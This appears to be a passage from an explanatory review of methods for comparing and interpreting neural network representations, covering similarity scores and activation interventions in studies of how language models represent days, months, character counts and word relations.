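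*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only lists of neighbours, whereas CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses numerical values. To separate the two differences, the paper compares representations with a global score that doesn't use numerical values. A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs in each representation with the shortest possible set of links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees.

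On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with the models' size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. take this as evidence that convergence extends to the global structure.

But much of a minimum spanning tree is local, because it links every input to its nearest neighbour and those links make up at least half of its edges. The two scores may therefore agree so well because they largely measure the same thing.

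Their test of distances is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two representations, relative to a typical large distance in each. Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

| Strictness τ | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
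|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more heavily, so You and colleagues expected the scores to fall. More importantly, the scores also rose less with model size as the comparison became stricter. Larger models were more alike in which inputs they grouped together, but there was much weaker evidence that the distances between inputs were also more alike.

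The figures for neighbour overlap are about what we would expect if the two distances typically differed by 15–20%. That is rough agreement, although it may not mean much in high-dimensional data, where most distances are similar anyway. So the disagreement with Gröger and colleagues is smaller than it appears. Both studies find that neighbours converge more clearly than distances, and they differ mainly on whether convergence extends beyond close neighbours.

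### Is one number worse than a plot?

All these scores discard even more information than a plot does. A flat plot of 1,000 inputs keeps 2,000 numbers, while a score keeps one. Yan and colleagues call aggregated scores like these overly simplistic and hard to interpret, and Saha and colleagues object that the scores hide how agreement is distributed over the inputs. A neighbour overlap of 0.5, for example, could mean that every input shares half of its neighbours, or that half of the inputs share all of them and the rest share none.

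The objection is correct about the amount of information, but the 2,000 numbers in a plot don't directly measure how alike two networks are. Readers have to judge that by eye from two pictures without common axes, and they may disagree. A score has a stated definition, so two people with the same activations get the same result and can argue about whether the definition suits the question. We can compare the score with its value for shuffled inputs or untrained networks, and we can recalculate it on many random samples of the inputs and report the range as an error bar. For a claim about two kinds of network, the error bar should also cover several copies of each, trained from different random weights, because resampling the inputs doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

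Error bars don't show which inputs or features differ, though. We can often identify the inputs by looking at individual scores instead of the average. Neighbour overlap is an average of one value per input, so we already have the values needed to list the inputs with the lowest overlap. The aligned space of Saha and colleagues also provides a score for each input.

Identifying which features two networks share is harder than scoring their overall similarity. Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of one network and checked, one at a time, how strongly they appeared in the other network's table of inner products. In the last hidden layer of two CIFAR-10 networks, only about ten components matched well, which is also the number of classes. This method identifies the directions that the two networks share, but it doesn't show what those directions represent or whether the many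 small components that didn't match are noise or something the networks use.

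## Whether the network uses what the plot shows

Plots and similarity scores describe a layer's activations, but a network's output also depends on what the later layers do with them. A direction that dominates a plot may have no effect on the output, and a direction with too little variance to show up in the plot can control an answer, as the hard feature did in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied. To tell these cases apart, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

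### Moving a point along the plot

Suppose a plot shows a language model's activation vectors for the seven days of the week in a circle. A basic test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a question about Monday and the same question about Thursday, and record the activation vectors h and h′ at the same layer and token.
2. Run the Monday question again, but move h to the position of h′ in the plotted plane and leave everything perpendicular to the plane as it was.
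3. Let the model finish, and check whether it now gives the answer for Thursday.
4. Repeat with moves of the same length in other directions.

If the columns of R are two perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, the new vector in step 2 is

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h).

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a network. If random pushes of the same length change the output as much, the effect is not specific to the plane. Replacing h completely with h′ is also a useful comparison because it shows how much this layer can change the answer at that token. Researchers often measure the change in logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities.

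### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months in circles. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and looked at groups of similar directions. The first principal component of a group mostly reflected intensity and the circles usually appeared in the second and third, so a standard plot of the first two would have shown the circle from the side.

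They then gave three models questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. So GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic that its circles for days and months seem suited to, even though the circles are clear.

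For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle within the first five principal components of the activations at the day or month token. They moved each point to the position of another day or month on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, and usually more than replacing all five components. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

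Averaging the rest of the vector stops other copies of the same information from interfering. But it also means the experiment shows only that the circle is enough to determine the day. The model may normally rely on other directions as well.

Two planes can also show the same circle even though moving points in them affects the answer differently. In layer 8 of Mistral, one plane was fitted to the day questions and another came from the sparse autoencoder. Moving points favoured the new answer by an average of 2.58 logits in the first plane and 2.01 in the second. Two layers earlier, moving points in the autoencoder's plane favoured the new answer by 2.32 logits, but moving them in the plane fitted to the questions did not favour it.

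### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. Its activations at the token that names the month do form a circle of months, which suggests that the model moves six steps around the circle, like a clock. But the model combines the month with the number in layer 18, at the last token of the question, where it adds 6 to 8 because August is the eighth month. Later layers convert the result, 14, to February.

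The best evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues found a small set of directions that carries the result, and copied the values along them from month questions into plain sums such as "a+b=". In over 60% of cases, the model then produced the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they gave different numbers after the transfer, so the model must have stored more than a position on the month circle. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, the transferred sum was still right in 63% of cases.

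The addition does involve circles, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On a circle with a period of 10, the sums 2 and 14 lie at different places although both mean February, so colouring the points by month would not reveal this circle. Within layer 18, the addition depends mostly on 28 units, about 0.2% of one part of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%.

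Both sets of measurements can be right, although this result seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who call the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Moving a point on the month circle changes which month the model uses as input, and any method of calculating the answer depends on that month. The intervention therefore shows that later layers use the position on the circle, but not that they calculate the answer by moving around it. The studies also used different models, so the comparison is inexact, and Feucht and colleagues do not establish how Llama turns 14 into February.

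### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the days lie on a smooth ring, a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B. The shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

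They then gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moved its activations the same distance in different directions, and measured which hour it predicted after each move.

| Move | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction perpendicular to the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
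| Outside the ring's plane, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Outside the ring's plane, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

The shift along the ring is visible on a plot but has practically no effect on the predicted hour. The main direction for clock time does not show up on that plot because it is nearly perpendicular (88°) to the plane of the ring. In sentences that named 22 different hours, this direction was the first principal component, and the ring lay in the second and third. Someone who plotted only the ring because it looked more interesting would have missed the direction that matters for predicting the time.

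Gupta and colleagues also checked whether ordinary text fills the gaps between the days. In a plot of 32,799 web excerpts that ended in the name of a day, the gaps seemed full because the plot laid many shifted copies of the ring on top of each other. The scatter of the points for each day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. But when the researchers put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven separate clusters.

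### Counting characters in six dimensions

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens instead of a visible page, so it must track how many characters are already on the line. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the activation vectors in layer 2. They ran PCA on the 150 averages.

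Six components held 95% of the variance among the averages. In a plot of the first three, the counts form a curve like a helix. This plot leaves out a more complicated twist in the other three components, so two counts on neighbouring turns of the helix may be farther apart than they look. The six components presumably hold much less of the variance among individual tokens, which differ in many ways besides their position on the line.

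PCA can itself produce curves when data change smoothly along a scale, so the helix alone would be weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the count directions by deleting them from an early layer. The model got much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions got only slightly worse. They compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting directions can also remove other features that share them, but Gurnee and colleagues consider that less likely here because the count is active at nearly every token.

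The other test changed the count instead of removing it. On the last line of one prompt, the model had reached 42 characters. If μ₄₂ is the average activation vector for that count and μ_c the average for another count c, the change is

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Making this change in only the six plotted dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

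The weights of later layers can also reveal relationships that a plot of the activations hides. Haiku represents line width on its own curve, and some attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer's attention, compare the width with the character count. In the activations, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its weights, the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no relationship between counts and widths.

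A model can have a more regular curve and still be worse at the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares small sets of added weights, one trained on line breaking and another trained to produce an idealised helix. The set trained on the helix had higher geometric alignment over counts from 20 to 300 (0.34 against 0.19), but its line-breaking error was also higher, at 7.3 characters against 4.6.

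### Shapes hidden by word length

Sometimes a regular shape appears only after researchers remove other directions. The step from "man" to "woman" should resemble the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words should form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the steps point the same way but differ in length. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes among the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the language model Gemma-2-2b, and at first found mostly noise.

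They examined the model's early activations to find out why, and found that the main direction among the differences between words was word length. An invented example shows how this distorts a trapezoid. Suppose the step from a country to its capital adds 3 in one direction, and another direction represents the number of letters. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (3, −1), and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (3, −7). Their cosine similarity is 0.66. Without the length direction, both steps are (3, 0) and the similarity is 1.

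Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractors. It keeps the directions in which steps for different relations differ most compared with steps for the same relation. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer, so a plot can hide a regular pattern that is in the activations. However, the method uses the relation labels, so word pairs that weren't used to choose the directions would be a better test.

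The clearer shapes also don't show whether the model uses them. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding a direction for a relation to a model's activations made the model perform the corresponding task, which is better evidence of use. A distractor can still be useful to the model. Word length is irrelevant to naming the capital of Switzerland, but Haiku needs the length of each token to decide where to break a line.

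### Low-dimensional copies that fail on new data

If the leading directions contained everything a network used, the network would still work without the others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that predicted closing brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To find the bracket that needs closing, the second layer's attention compares a query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens. The researchers replaced the query and key vectors with their projections onto the leading directions, then ran the rest of the model.

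With only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often gave different answers from the original, which was still nearly perfect. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. At depths of 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional simplified model did poorly in some cases that the original got right.

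The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which can be enough for easy sequences but not for harder ones. A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues let each token attend only to the highest-scoring earlier token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deep nesting.

They found a similar problem in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16. When they did this to the most affected head, which seems to copy words from earlier in the code, they compared the simplified model with the original on characters in repeated words that the original had predicted correctly. The two agreed on 75% of these characters in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages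 not seen in training. The gap did not appear in more deeply nested Java code, so new data do not always reveal the effect of the missing dimensions.

One possible cause of these gaps is that the researchers chose the leading directions from familiar data, in which some features hardly vary. Choosing them from more varied data might then help, but not if a feature varies little even across inputs for which the network depends on it. In both cases, a plot could pass every fidelity check on the inputs used to make it and still lack directions that the network depends on for other inputs. The experiments cover only small models. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time, and simplifying several together could widen the gaps.

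### Where interventions can mislead

An intervention can push activations to places where the network never puts them. The straight line from Monday to Thursday, for example, cuts across the inside of the ring. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight moves with moves along a curve fitted through the average activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the model's prediction passed smoothly through the days in between, but along the straight line it jumped between days that were not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated tokens became more likely near the middle of the straight line than any single answer of the right type.

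They also measured how far the outputs departed from those that the model normally produces. Lower values are more natural.

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A strange output after moving the activations in a straight line may therefore be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Moving them along a curve is safer, but the curve is still a guess wherever there are no data. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations in layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved them around the ring in layer 2 instead, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. This pattern fits seven separate states better than a continuous scale, although part of the effect came from the scores for the names of the days.

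Moving activations along a badly chosen direction can also give a false positive. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but no later layer uses it. Unit 2 is 0 for both, but any negative value would make the network output "dog". If we move a cat's activations along the diagonal (1, 1) until their projection onto it matches a dog's, they change from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes to "dog", so the network appears to use the diagonal to distinguish cats from dogs. But the output changed only because unit 2 became negative, and on normal inputs unit 2 is 0 for both animals, so the network can't use it to distinguish them.

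Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that methods which search for influential directions can produce such "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even reasonable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Whether each part of a move also occurs on normal inputs is worth checking, whoever is right about the definition. Feucht and colleagues used one of the disputed methods to find their directions, so the transfer between tasks and the tests on individual units make their case considerably stronger.

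A negative result can mislead as well, because another part of the network may hold the same information and make up for the change. A positive result applies to the inputs, layer and token position that the researchers tested. For example, Feucht and colleagues tested Llama only on counting forwards, so the model might use a different method to find the month four months before July.
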